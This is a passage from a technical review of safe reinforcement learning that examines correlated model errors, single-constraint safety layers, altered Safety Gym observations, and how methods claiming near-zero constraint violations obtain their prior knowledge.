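Here *d* is the distance to an obstacle, *d*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance allowed, ḋ is how fast the distance is changing, and *k* is a weight. A state counts as safe if φ is at most zero. With *d*<sub>min</sub> = 0.2 metres and *k* = 2.54, the weight Zhao and colleagues calculated for a robot arm, a robot at rest half a metre from the obstacle has φ = −0.3. If it approaches at 0.2 metres per second from the same distance, φ is about +0.2 and the safeguard has to act. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses distance and relative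 speed, estimated from Safety Gym's lidar and speed sensor.

The networks in PPO, CPO and the Lagrangian methods receive the whole observation, so they can learn combinations of state variables from data. Correlation is a more obvious problem when an algorithm's formulas assume that variables or constraints are independent, as in many model-based and action-correction methods.

### Independent errors and the wrong margin

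A model-based method needs to know how wrong its predictions might be. SMBPO, the algorithm that Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, uses a common design. Several neural networks each predict the next state as a set of bell curves, one per variable:

$$\hat T_i(s,a) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(s,a),\; \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i^2(s,a))\big)$$

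μ<sub>i</sub> is the next state that network *i* predicts, and σ<sub>i</sub>² contains the variance of the error in each variable. "Diag" means that the covariance matrix has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, where it would otherwise describe how the errors move together. Each network sees the whole current state, so it can learn that two joints usually bend together. But it can't express that if one joint bends further than predicted, the other probably will too. Gaussian processes, another way to make predictions with error estimates, have the same limitation if a researcher fits a separate process to each variable.

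The simplification saves a lot of parameters. Point has 60 observed variables, so it takes 60 variances, while a full covariance matrix would contain 1,830 separate numbers for Point and 5,460 for Doggo.

To see what the simplification can cost, let *x* and *y* be the forward positions of a walking robot's left and right front feet, in centimetres. The left foot must not get too far ahead of the right. The model predicts that the next step will end 2.8 centimetres short of this limit, and the error in each foot's position has a variance of 1. With ρ as the correlation between the two errors, the variance of the error in *x* − *y* is

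$$\mathrm{Var}(x-y) = 1 + 1 - 2\rho$$

If the body lurches forward unexpectedly, both feet end up further forward than predicted, which makes ρ positive. If it twists, one foot ends up further forward than predicted and the other less far, which makes ρ negative. The values in the table hold if the errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Variance of *x* − *y* | Chance of a violation | Margin needed for a 2.4% chance |
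|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 7.5% | 3.9 cm |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.4% | 2.8 cm |
| +0.9 | 0.2 | about 2 in 10 billion | 0.9 cm |

A model that assumes independent errors gives a violation probability of 2.4% in all three cases. Over 1,000 such steps, it would predict 24 violations, just within Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 violations. With a correlation of −0.9, there would actually be about 75. With a correlation of +0.9, the robot stays farther from the limit than it needs to, because it could go within 0.9 centimetres of it at a 2.4% risk.

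Which sign of the correlation is dangerous depends on the constraint. If safety depended on *x* + *y*, the first and last rows would swap. A designer who knows which combination matters can have the model predict it directly. The variables *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* carry the same information as *x* and *y*, but their errors are uncorrelated here because the original errors have equal variance. A model that treats errors as independent would then learn the correct variance for *x* − *y*, the gap between the feet.

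Another option is to bound the sum of the absolute errors over all variables, as Zhao and colleagues do, which works whatever the correlation. In the example, the standard deviation of *x* − *y* can't exceed 2, the sum of the standard deviations for the two feet, so the chance of a violation can't exceed 8.1%. But keeping that chance below 2.4% for every possible correlation takes a margin of about 4 centimetres, over four times what the robot needs when the correlation is +0.9.

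### What an ensemble can recover

Each member of an ensemble, such as SMBPO's group of networks, predicts a whole next state, so the differences between members can reveal a correlation that no single member represents. Suppose one member predicts that the robot's body will twist left and another predicts that it will twist right. One puts the left foot 1 centimetre ahead of the average prediction and the right foot 1 centimetre behind it, and the other does the reverse. Their predicted gaps between the feet differ by 4 centimetres. An algorithm accounts for this difference if it calculates the cost separately for each member's predicted state. If it first reduces the predictions to an average and a spread for each foot, it loses the correlation between the feet.

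The planner in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) preserves the connection. It follows each ensemble member through a whole sequence of actions and adds up the worst predicted cost at each step:

$$c(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \sum_{t} \beta^t \max_b\, c\big(s^b_{t+1}\big)$$

*s*<sup>b</sup> is the state that member *b* predicts, and β gives later steps less weight. The planner's search, however, treats variables separately. It draws candidate action sequences from a bell curve with an independent spread for each motor at each step, then moves the curve towards the best candidates. If half of the best candidates pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, the new curve may be centred on driving straight through it. Liu and colleagues' method can avoid acting on this average because it carries out the best individual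 candidate, chosen from those with acceptable predicted costs if there are any.

SMBPO instead picks a member at random for each step of a simulated sequence. This preserves correlations between variables in the members' predictions for that step, but partly cancels errors that persist over time. If one member always predicts 1 centimetre too far left and another 1 centimetre too far right, each drifts 10 centimetres over the ten steps that SMBPO simulates. Switching between them at random gives a typical drift of about 3 centimetres. Thomas and colleagues consider the worst prediction in their theory, but use the average over members in practice. They found the average worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and discouraged exploration.

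Small ensembles also miss many violations. Liu and colleagues used four members for Point and five for Car. In the example, where the probability of a violation is 7.5%, the chance that at least one of four members would predict it is only 27%, even if the members behaved like independent draws from the true distribution.

More training data doesn't fix this, because the ensemble members then tend to agree and their differences no longer show how state variables are correlated. Each SMBPO network still models any remaining randomness with errors that are independent across state variables. It is unclear how much this matters in Safety Gym, because the physics simulator is largely deterministic and much of the remaining randomness probably comes from information missing from the observation. Early in training, when data are scarce and safe exploration is hardest, differences between members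 may provide most of the useful information about correlation.

Some correlation between errors also returns as a model predicts several steps ahead. Suppose the next position equals the current position plus the velocity, and every new error is independent with a variance of 1. An error in the first predicted velocity then carries over into the second predicted position, so after two steps the errors in position and velocity have a correlation of about 0.4. The errors also grow. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) describe a conflict between accumulating model errors and the need to estimate accurately whether a policy meets its constraints.

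An overall measure of uncertainty can't replace information about correlation. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trust a model's prediction only where its entropy is below a threshold. For two normally distributed errors, correlations of −0.9 and +0.9 lower the entropy by the same amount, even though in the example one triples the risk and the other nearly eliminates it. Their method also learns to avoid the failures that the model predicts, so it doesn't rely on entropy alone.

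### The safety layer in a corner

Constraints can also depend on each other. For example, a robot's distances to two walls both change when it moves. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a safety layer that predicts such distances separately and corrects the robot's action for at most one of them.

The method starts with continuous safety signals, each of which has to stay below a limit *C*<sub>i</sub>. For each signal, a small neural network learns how the action will change it:

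$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^{\top} a$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) describes how strongly each component of the action *a* raises signal *i*. The prediction is linear in the action, though *g*<sub>i</sub> can depend on the state in a complicated way. The layer then looks for the safe action closest to μ, the action the policy proposes. If no more than one constraint affects the answer, it is

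$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_i^{\top}\mu + \bar c_i - C_i}{g_i^{\top} g_i}\right) \qquad\qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda_{i^*}\, g_{i^*}$$

where *i*\* is the constraint with the largest λ. The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit, and the correction removes exactly that amount. This takes three lines of code and almost no computing time.

A robot is in a right-angled corner, 1 centimetre from both the wall on its right and the wall ahead. The policy proposes moving 5 centimetres right and 4 forward, which would overshoot the walls by 4 and 3 centimetres. The layer corrects only the larger overshoot. The new action is 1 centimetre right and 4 forward, so the robot still hits the wall ahead. The closest safe action would be to move 1 centimetre in each direction.

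Correcting for one wall and then the other would solve this case, because moving less to the right doesn't change the distance to the wall ahead. In a sharper corner, moving away from one wall can mean moving towards the other. Suppose the robot is in the tip of a 37-degree corner, with *g*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and *g*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.8, 0.6), and the policy proposes a move of (5, 5). This would break the first constraint by 5 centimetres but satisfy the second with 1 centimetre to spare. The layer changes the move to (0, 5), which satisfies the first constraint but now breaks the second by 3 centimetres. The closest safe action is to stay still.

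Dalal and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume only one constraint is active at a time, because only one obstacle can be closest. But the second-closest obstacle may also be within reach. They tested the layer on four tasks, two with a ball in a confined space and two with a spaceship between walls, using ten seeds for each. They report no violations and no trouble near corners.

The safety margins probably helped. The layer began correcting the ball's movement at a distance of 0.1 from the walls of a space 1 unit wide, and the spaceship's at 0.05. If the layer ignores the second wall in one step, that wall may have the largest overshoot in the next, and the layer can correct it before a collision if the margin is wide enough. The reported zero also doesn't cover all the harm, because the published counts come from evaluation episodes. The layer first learned from 1,000 episodes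 of random actions per task, which ended early if the agent violated a constraint.

Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal. In a brief test on their simplest task, this worked about as well as using separate signals, but it doesn't fully solve the corner problem because the smaller distance is not linear in the action there. If the robot is equally far from both walls and random actions are spread evenly in all directions, the best linear fit gives rightward and forward movement a weight of one half each. The layer would change the earlier proposal of 5 centimetres right and 4 forward to 1.5 and 0.5, which still overshoots the right wall by half a centimetre. It would not correct a move of 5 centimetres right and 5 backwards, because the two terms cancel.

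A more reliable solution is to check combinations of constraints. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for four-rotor drones, has five constraints on an action with three components, so at most three independent constraints can determine the answer. The exact version of the method checks all 26 possible combinations and picks the closest safe action. The Point robot has two motors, so with 20 obstacles at level 2 of the Goal task, the same approach would need 211 combinations. That is still manageable, but the result depends on how accurately the effects of each action are predicted. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) steers a simulated robot around the edge of a square region. Two constraints apply at every corner, and enforcing only one of them fails there.

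The filter that Eisele and colleagues train also uses a single straight boundary for each state and allows only the actions on one side of it. In a right-angled corner with no margin left and two motors that each range from −1 to 1, such a filter can still be safe, but any boundary that excludes every unsafe action also excludes at least half of the safe ones.

The evidence from Safety Gym is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added the safety layer to PPO, cost rates in two sets of environments were 1.03 and 1.07 times those of plain PPO. They attribute this to the unrealistic assumption that costs are linear and to the lack of a bound on the network's errors. Their cost was zero outside hazards, so if the layer learned from that cost, the signal gave no warning until the robot was inside one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, a safety layer more than halved violations during training.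 Neither study isolated the effect of assuming a single active constraint.

### What researchers did about lidar

Lidar readings are hard to predict partly because a small turn can move a hazard from one bin to the next. Suppose a model gives a hazard even odds of ending up in either of two neighboring bins. Ignoring the overlap between bins, one will read 0.8 and the other 0. If the model predicts the two readings independently, there is a one-in-four chance that it predicts 0 for both, as if the hazard had vanished, and the same chance that it predicts 0.8 for both, as if there were two hazards.

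Liu and colleagues replaced the pseudo-lidar with the relative coordinates of the objects the robot perceives, which they describe as "more friendly to dynamics model learning". They also removed some noisy readings, such as the accelerometer's vertical axis. When the robot drives forward, the coordinates of fixed hazards all change by the same amount, and when it turns, they all rotate by the same angle. Relative coordinates also help with safety because the model directly predicts the obstacle's position minus the robot's position, which is a difference like *x* − *y*.

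The hazards are still correlated, because an error in the robot's predicted movement shifts all of them together. Suppose four hazards lie in an arc ahead of the robot, which has a 5% chance of overshooting far enough to reach them all. The chance of hitting at least one is 5%. A model that treats the four predictions as independent would estimate this chance at about 19% and keep the robot further away than necessary.

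Zhao and colleagues' model predicts only the 12 motion sensor readings, leaving out lidar because it is "difficult to predict". This can work if the hazards don't move, because a safeguard can calculate the next distance to a hazard from the current distance and the robot's movement. It would work less well with gremlins, which move.

For *SafeDreamer*, a method that plans inside a learned world model, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) also modified the state representation to make model learning easier. They cite Liu and colleagues and two later studies as precedents. Their camera experiments used a rear view as well as the usual forward one. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts readings from a 36-beam lidar into points on a fixed map before checking for collisions.

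Researchers change the observations in other suites too. Because contact forces are difficult to model, Thomas and colleagues removed them from the observations of a four-legged and a humanoid robot. These forces are strongly linked, since lifting one foot shifts weight onto the others. Removing them therefore removes part of the difficulty of the original tasks.

### Why altered observations make scores incomparable

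Two algorithms that train in the same arena with different observations are solving different problems. Coordinates can include details that pseudo-lidar loses, such as a hazard's exact direction or a second hazard in the same bin, so they may make a better policy possible. They also make learning easier. A lower violation count could come from either effect or from the algorithm itself.

Liu and colleagues' planner needed about 10,000 steps to learn PointGoal1, including 5,000 random ones, while TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. They describe their planner as 40 times more efficient, although these figures give a factor of 400. They used OpenAI's implementation of TRPO-Lagrangian and don't specify whether it received coordinates or lidar. If it received lidar, the difference in observations may account for part of the gap.

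Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a more ordinary planner, which used the same learned models but subtracted a penalty for predicted violations instead of rejecting unsafe action sequences. That planner had 184 violations in the first 10,000 training steps on PointGoal1, while their method had 16. This comparison is much cleaner because the observations can't explain the difference, though it comes from only three seeds.

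Huang and colleagues used identical settings for all their SafeDreamer experiments, which makes their internal comparisons fairer. But their scores can't be compared directly with standard Safety-Gymnasium results, because they also lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2. Dividing every score by PPO's helps only if PPO trained with the same observations. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the observations would require running both algorithms with both kinds of observation, which means four sets of runs instead of two.

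### Testing correlation on its own

The claim that correlated variables cause violations in these benchmarks is an inference, not an experimental result. Dalal, Thomas, Liu, Zhao and their colleagues changed several parts of an algorithm or its observations at once, so none of their comparisons varied correlation alone. The arithmetic shows that independent errors can triple a risk or make it hard to tell that there is none, but not how often this happens to a robot in training. Correlated joints may also help explain why some algorithms that steer simple robots well fail to learn walking, but walking robots also have more motors and can fall over, and those differences could be enough to explain the failure.

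A direct test could add random disturbances to a robot's two front feet and set their correlation to −0.9, 0 or +0.9 while keeping each foot's variance the same. Researchers could then train the same algorithm once with a diagonal covariance matrix and once with a full one. If correlation matters as the example suggests, and safety depends on the gap between the feet, the diagonal version should break the limit more often than the full version at −0.9 and keep a larger safety margin than necessary at +0.9. The two should perform about equally at 0.

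An easier test is to replace *x* and *y* with *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* in the observation and in the model's predictions. The information stays the same, so a clear change in violations would mean that the algorithm depends on how the state is expressed as variables. Researchers can also first compare the model's predictions with the outcomes in recorded training data and calculate the correlations between the errors. If those correlations are close to zero for the variables that determine safety, a full covariance matrix is unlikely to help.

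## Methods that report almost no violations

Ray and colleagues observed that an agent without a model or a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* makes the stronger claim that an agent can't avoid all failures if it learns purely online and its only information about danger is a signal that reads 1 after a failure. Before the agent's first failure, the signal has always been 0, so nothing in its data distinguishes the edge of a cliff from open ground.

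Several methods still report very few or no violations. They don't contradict this argument, because each gets information about danger from another source: a hand-written model, recorded accidents, or a cost that rises before it reaches the limit. A count of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the agent had before counting began.

### Checking every action against a proof

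Verifiably safe reinforcement learning (VSRL) needs the most prior knowledge. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) starts with equations for how the robot and obstacles move. A theorem prover then proves that a rule for choosing actions keeps the robot safe as long as the equations hold.

In their simplest example, a robot moves along a line towards a fixed obstacle at speed *v*. It chooses an acceleration *a* every *T* seconds and can brake at a rate of up to *B*. If *D* is the distance to the obstacle minus an allowance for measurement error, the rule permits *a* only if

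$$2BD > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

This means that after accelerating at *a* for one interval, the robot still has room to stop. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at up to 2 metres per second squared and decides every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.41 metres of clearance to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, but only 0.35 metres to hold its speed. At 0.38 metres, it may hold its speed or accelerate gently, but not at 1 metre per second squared. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the program substitutes a random permitted one.

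The agent sees only images, so Hunt and colleagues also train an object detector before reinforcement learning begins. They need one picture of each dangerous object and one of the background, which a program combines into training images. The detector ignores objects that matter only for reward, and the policy learns about those from the full image.

| Environment | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: unsafe actions | PPO: reward | VSRL: reward |
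|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses, avoiding circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Driving to a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up litter among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

These are medians over at least four runs. In the litter environment, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the rule, because hitting an obstacle scatters new litter for it to collect. Both algorithms had trouble with the last two tasks, including the one that resembles Safety Gym's Goal. PPO is the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether VSRL is better than other safe methods.

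The zeros are credible because a theorem predicts them. But the theorem assumes that the equations cover everything the obstacles can do, that the detector's error never exceeds a stated bound, and that a safe action is always available. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, which is reasonable for a fixed obstacle, but nobody has equations that predict a pedestrian's next step. The proof would still work for a model in which pedestrians can move in any direction up to some top speed, but the robot would then have to keep well away from everyone.

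### Learning to predict failure

A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability of a future failure from the current state and a proposed action. The agent learns it from experience, without hand-written equations. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains the critic to overestimate this probability. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

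The paper's bound on the probability of failure after each policy update is

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\Big)$$

Here χ is the failure probability the designer allows, ζ is the sampling error, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates. The other symbols mean the same as in CPO's bound. The fraction in the brackets produces an overshoot of the same form as in that bound, and it can be just as large. Subtracting Δ lowers the bound, so deliberate overestimation acts as the safety margin that CPO lacked in the 2019 Safety Gym tests.

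In five simulated tasks, the method's failure rates were up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe exploration methods. The baselines were CPO, an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty for failing, and a critic that used an ensemble instead of overestimation. Even with χ set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times early in training because the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes.

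This agent had no prior data, although in the walking task every method began with a controller that could already stand. Its violation count was low partly because of how failure was defined. In the two navigation tasks, the agent fails only when time spent in traps has used up its health counter, so shorter visits don't count, whereas Safety Gym would have counted every step in a trap.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic on recorded violations before the agent starts its task. It also uses two policies. The task policy proposes actions to earn reward. If the critic rates an action as too risky, a recovery policy acts instead and tries to reduce the risk. The training data then list the action the task policy proposed instead of the one taken, so the task policy learns that its risky proposals only trigger a recovery. Without this relabelling,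 the agent rarely completed the task.

For most tasks, the researchers collected the recorded violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The data for the simplest navigation task contained 455 violations in 8,000 steps. The data for a maze with camera images contained 3,466 in 20,000 steps, and the data for a physical surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, contained 649 in 6,000 steps. Once training began, the agent committed almost no violations in the simplest navigation task.

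Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by the ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the physical robot. When violations are rare, a single one changes this ratio greatly. An agent with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no violations and 50 if it has one.

Every baseline with a safety critic received the same recorded data, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But most of Recovery RL's advantage depended on those data. When a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, removing the pretraining hurt performance badly, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. The method didn't need many recorded violations, though. It still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would include about 18 violations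 if the proportion stayed the same.

### Distrusting the learned model

A model-based agent can reject a dangerous plan without trying it, provided that its model predicts the danger. CAP, which Ma, Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), builds on the planner of Liu and colleagues and inflates every predicted cost:

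$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a) \qquad\qquad \kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where *u* measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets how much that uncertainty matters. The update has the same form as a Lagrangian penalty weight. If the real cost is above the limit, the planner trusts its model less in the next episode, so CAP can gradually compensate for a model that keeps predicting too little cost.

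In the best-known result, CAP exceeded the speed limit for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in an average of 1.7 out of 100 training episodes. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the table gives the number of episodes with a violation.

| Task | Algorithm | Training episodes | Violating episodes | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 0 | 670 |
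| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 |
| Car racing | CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| Car racing | PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | 101.3 | −3.2 |
| Car racing | FOCOPS | 200 | 172 | 16.2 |

Neither PPO-Lagrangian nor plain PPO violated the speed limit in its first 100 episodes, because neither had learned to run fast enough to break it. Comparing methods at equal return is fairer. PPO-Lagrangian needed 1,000 episodes to match CAP's return, and 108 of them violated the limit. CAP reached that return with far fewer violations mostly because it learned faster.

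HalfCheetah is also an unusually easy task for safe exploration. The robot starts out slow, and a cost based on speed grows as the robot approaches the limit, so the agent can learn about the constraint while it is still safe. In the racing task, the agent controls a car from camera images and must never let it skid. CAP violated this constraint in almost half of its episodes, which was still fewer than the baselines. PPO-Lagrangian came close to CAP's rate only because it did not learn to drive.

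Ma and colleagues also prove that, in problems with a finite number of states and actions, a large enough uncertainty penalty keeps every policy within the limit throughout training, with high probability. In 100 random gridworlds, CAP had no violations at all. However, those runs didn't use the penalty from the proof, which is

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

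for |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *K* rounds of training and *n* visits to the state-action pair. The gridworlds had 64 cells, and training took 30 rounds of 500 steps. With four moves per cell and δ = 0.05, a pair with an average number of visits would still have a penalty of about 1.3 at the end of training, more than the highest real cost of a step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty can leave the planner with no acceptable policy. They replaced it with κ/√*n*, so the gridworld result is good experimental evidence but doesn't come with the guarantee.

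### A guarantee step by step

ActSafe, from *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a conference in 2025 and has a guarantee for continuous states and actions. The proof that it is safe takes five steps:

1. The designer supplies at least one policy with an expected cost within the limit *d*.
2. After each episode, the agent fits a Gaussian process to its data. This gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. The agent keeps every model *f* for which |*f*<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>| ≤ βσ<sub>j</sub> for each state variable *j*. The model is calibrated, meaning that β is large enough for the true dynamics *f*\* to stay among these models throughout training, with probability at least 1 − δ.
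3. For each candidate policy, the agent finds the worst expected cost under any remaining model, *P*(π) = max<sub>f</sub> *J*<sub>C</sub>(π, *f*).
4. The agent runs only policies with *P*(π) ≤ *d*.
5. Since *f*\* is one of the remaining models, *J*<sub>C</sub>(π, *f*\*) ≤ *P*(π) ≤ *d*.

The full version also admits policies that are close enough to one with cost to spare.

Suppose the limit is 25, and the remaining models predict a cost of 5 to 20 for a wide detour and 10 to 40 for a gap between two hazards. The agent is allowed to take only the detour, even if the gap's true cost is 15. Experience from the detour may then narrow the prediction for the gap to 12 to 22, and the agent is then allowed to take it. ActSafe speeds this up by first choosing permitted policies that visit the most uncertain states, and pursuing reward only later. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never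 collect the data it needs before it can use the gap.

The guarantee concerns expected cost, so every policy could still average 25 unsafe steps per episode.

ActSafe never violated the constraint during ten episodes of exploration in two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that used the average prediction instead of the worst one violated the constraint, but earned more reward afterwards.

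For Safety Gym with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They argue that safety is impractical when a network starts from random weights, so they first gave every algorithm 200,000 warm-up steps with no safety requirement. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than CPO and two model-based methods, with ten seeds per task. Its reward was slightly below that of LAMBDA, the better of the two model-based methods.

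### Which assumptions fail in Safety Gym

A safe starting policy is the easiest assumption to satisfy. Safety Gym doesn't supply one, and a randomly initialised network usually isn't safe. But a robot that stands still in PointGoal1 incurs no cost, because it never starts inside a hazard and the hazards don't move. However, the agent learns very little by standing still, and doing so doesn't protect it from moving gremlins.

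ActSafe's proof also requires a smooth cost, meaning that a small change in the state can change the cost only by a limited amount. Safety Gym's cost violates this assumption because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The assumption would hold for hazards in CRAX's Goal task, where the cost rises gradually towards the centre. The proof requires smooth dynamics too, which is a doubtful assumption when a robot hits a pillar, because its velocity changes almost instantly.

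The Gaussian process has to predict the next state from the current one, but the agent receives only pseudo-lidar or camera readings. If two states with different futures produce the same reading, no function of the reading describes the true dynamics, so there is no correct function to calibrate the model against. Ensembles of neural networks have no general guarantee of calibration even when the agent observes the full state.

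The last assumption is that normally distributed noise disturbs every state variable. The proof uses this noise to blur small differences between models. Safety Gym's physics is largely deterministic, though, and as the noise approaches zero, the allowance for differences between policies becomes useless.

### Sampling possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address another gap between theory and practice. The worst case over all remaining models is generally impossible to calculate, so practical algorithms approximate it and lose the guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead draws a finite number of possible models and requires the policy to meet a stricter limit in every one. If at least one sample is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, a policy that passes is safe in reality. The limit has to be stricter by

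$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where *d*<sub>x</sub> is the number of state variables, *T* the number of steps in an episode, *C*<sub>max</sub> the highest cost of a step and σ<sub>w</sub> the standard deviation of the noise. The proof of safety no longer needs a smooth cost, but it depends even more visibly on noise.

The formula's requirements are very hard to meet at Safety Gym's scale. With 60 state variables and 1,000 steps, lowering the limit from 25 to no less than 15 requires a sample that matches the true dynamics to about a millionth of the noise. If *B*, the bound on how complicated the unknown dynamics can be, is 1, the theorem needs at least 32 trillion samples for a 95% chance of including one that close. With three state variables, the same part of the formula gives only 12.

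Vignola and colleagues point out that far fewer samples work in practice. In the same pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL met the constraint in every training iteration over five seeds, while a version that used only the average model violated it in both tasks. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with three seeds, starting from a policy and a model learned from recorded drives of the real car. The car stayed safe throughout online training and earned more reward than it had with the starting policy. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light touch counted for less than a crash.

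The race car experiment is some of the best evidence that cautious model-based learning can work outside a simulator. But this version of the method used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. As Vignola and colleagues describe it, the method assumes a calibrated model and a set of safe policies at the start, penalises uncertain predictions of cost, and adds a reward for exploring. They object that the exploration reward needs careful tuning. SBSRL instead requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states. This requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward would visit enough of them anyway.

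Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, don't aim for zero. Their algorithm, KBSE, learns a barrier function, which gives each state a non-negative number. The number is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most *c* per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within *T* steps is then at most

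$$\frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}$$

With η = 1, ν = 100 and *c* = 0.01, the bound is 3% for 200 steps and 11% for 1,000. KBSE replaces actions that would break the barrier's conditions. It needs a definition of the unsafe region but no equations of motion, because it estimates the barrier's average rise from the agent's data. This estimate improves as the agent explores, so the protection is weakest at the start of training. Majumdar and colleagues report higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular safe algorithms on standard control tasks.

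| Method | Prior knowledge | Violations reported during training | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | Verified equations of motion and a trained object detector | 0 unsafe actions in four environments | PPO, with 3,733 to 13,983 |
| Conservative Safety Critics | None, except a standing controller for the walking task | Failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier methods | CPO, an unconstrained learner, a failure penalty and an ensemble critic |
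| Recovery RL | Recorded data with 363 to 3,466 violations per task | Almost none in the simplest task, more in others | Lagrangian and penalty methods, mostly with the same data |
| CAP | Data from a random policy | 1.7 of 100 episodes on HalfCheetah, 93.3 of 200 in car racing | PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS |
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart | The cost function and a Gaussian process prior | No cost in ten episodes | An unsafe explorer and a version without caution |
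| ActSafe, Safety Gym | 200,000 steps of warm-up | Much less than the baselines | CPO and two model-based methods, with the same warm-up |
| SBSRL | A prior model, or recorded drives for the race car | None in two simulated tasks or on the race car | ActSafe in simulation, and versions that use only an average prediction |
| KBSE | A definition of the unsafe region | Allows violations up to a chosen probability | Popular safe algorithms that reuse past experience |

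### Whether earlier violations should count

The argument for not counting earlier violations is that they may do much less harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that people can collect the data under supervision, so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled accidents later. An engineer who slowly guides an arm into a soft bumper takes less risk than an agent that swings the arm at random. Violations in a simulator hurt nobody. Some recorded accidents happened during other work, and ignoring them would only waste the information.

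Data can also serve more than one agent. If *N* training runs share a dataset with *V*<sub>before</sub> violations, each run is responsible for

$$V = \frac{V_{\text{before}}}{N} + V_{\text{during}}$$

The dataset for Recovery RL's simplest navigation task contains 455 violations. If training from scratch caused 100 violations per run, using the dataset for only one run would be much worse than starting from scratch. Using it for five runs with no further violations would be slightly better, with 455 violations in total instead of 500.

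The argument for counting violations from the earlier phase is that they do real damage if they happen in the real world. The surgical robot touched its obstacles during data collection, even if that phase isn't called training. Leaving out the earlier phase also makes it easy to improve a score without making anything safer, because a researcher can do the riskiest exploration before the count starts.

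The uncounted cost can be large. ActSafe's warm-up lasted 200 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the robot had incurred a cost of about 110 per episode, as it would by spending its time evenly across PointGoal1, the warm-up would have included about 22,000 unsafe steps. An agent at the limit of 25 per episode would need 880 episodes to match that. Every baseline had the same warm-up, so the ranking is fair, but the costs are not comparable with a Safety Gym score that counts from the first step.

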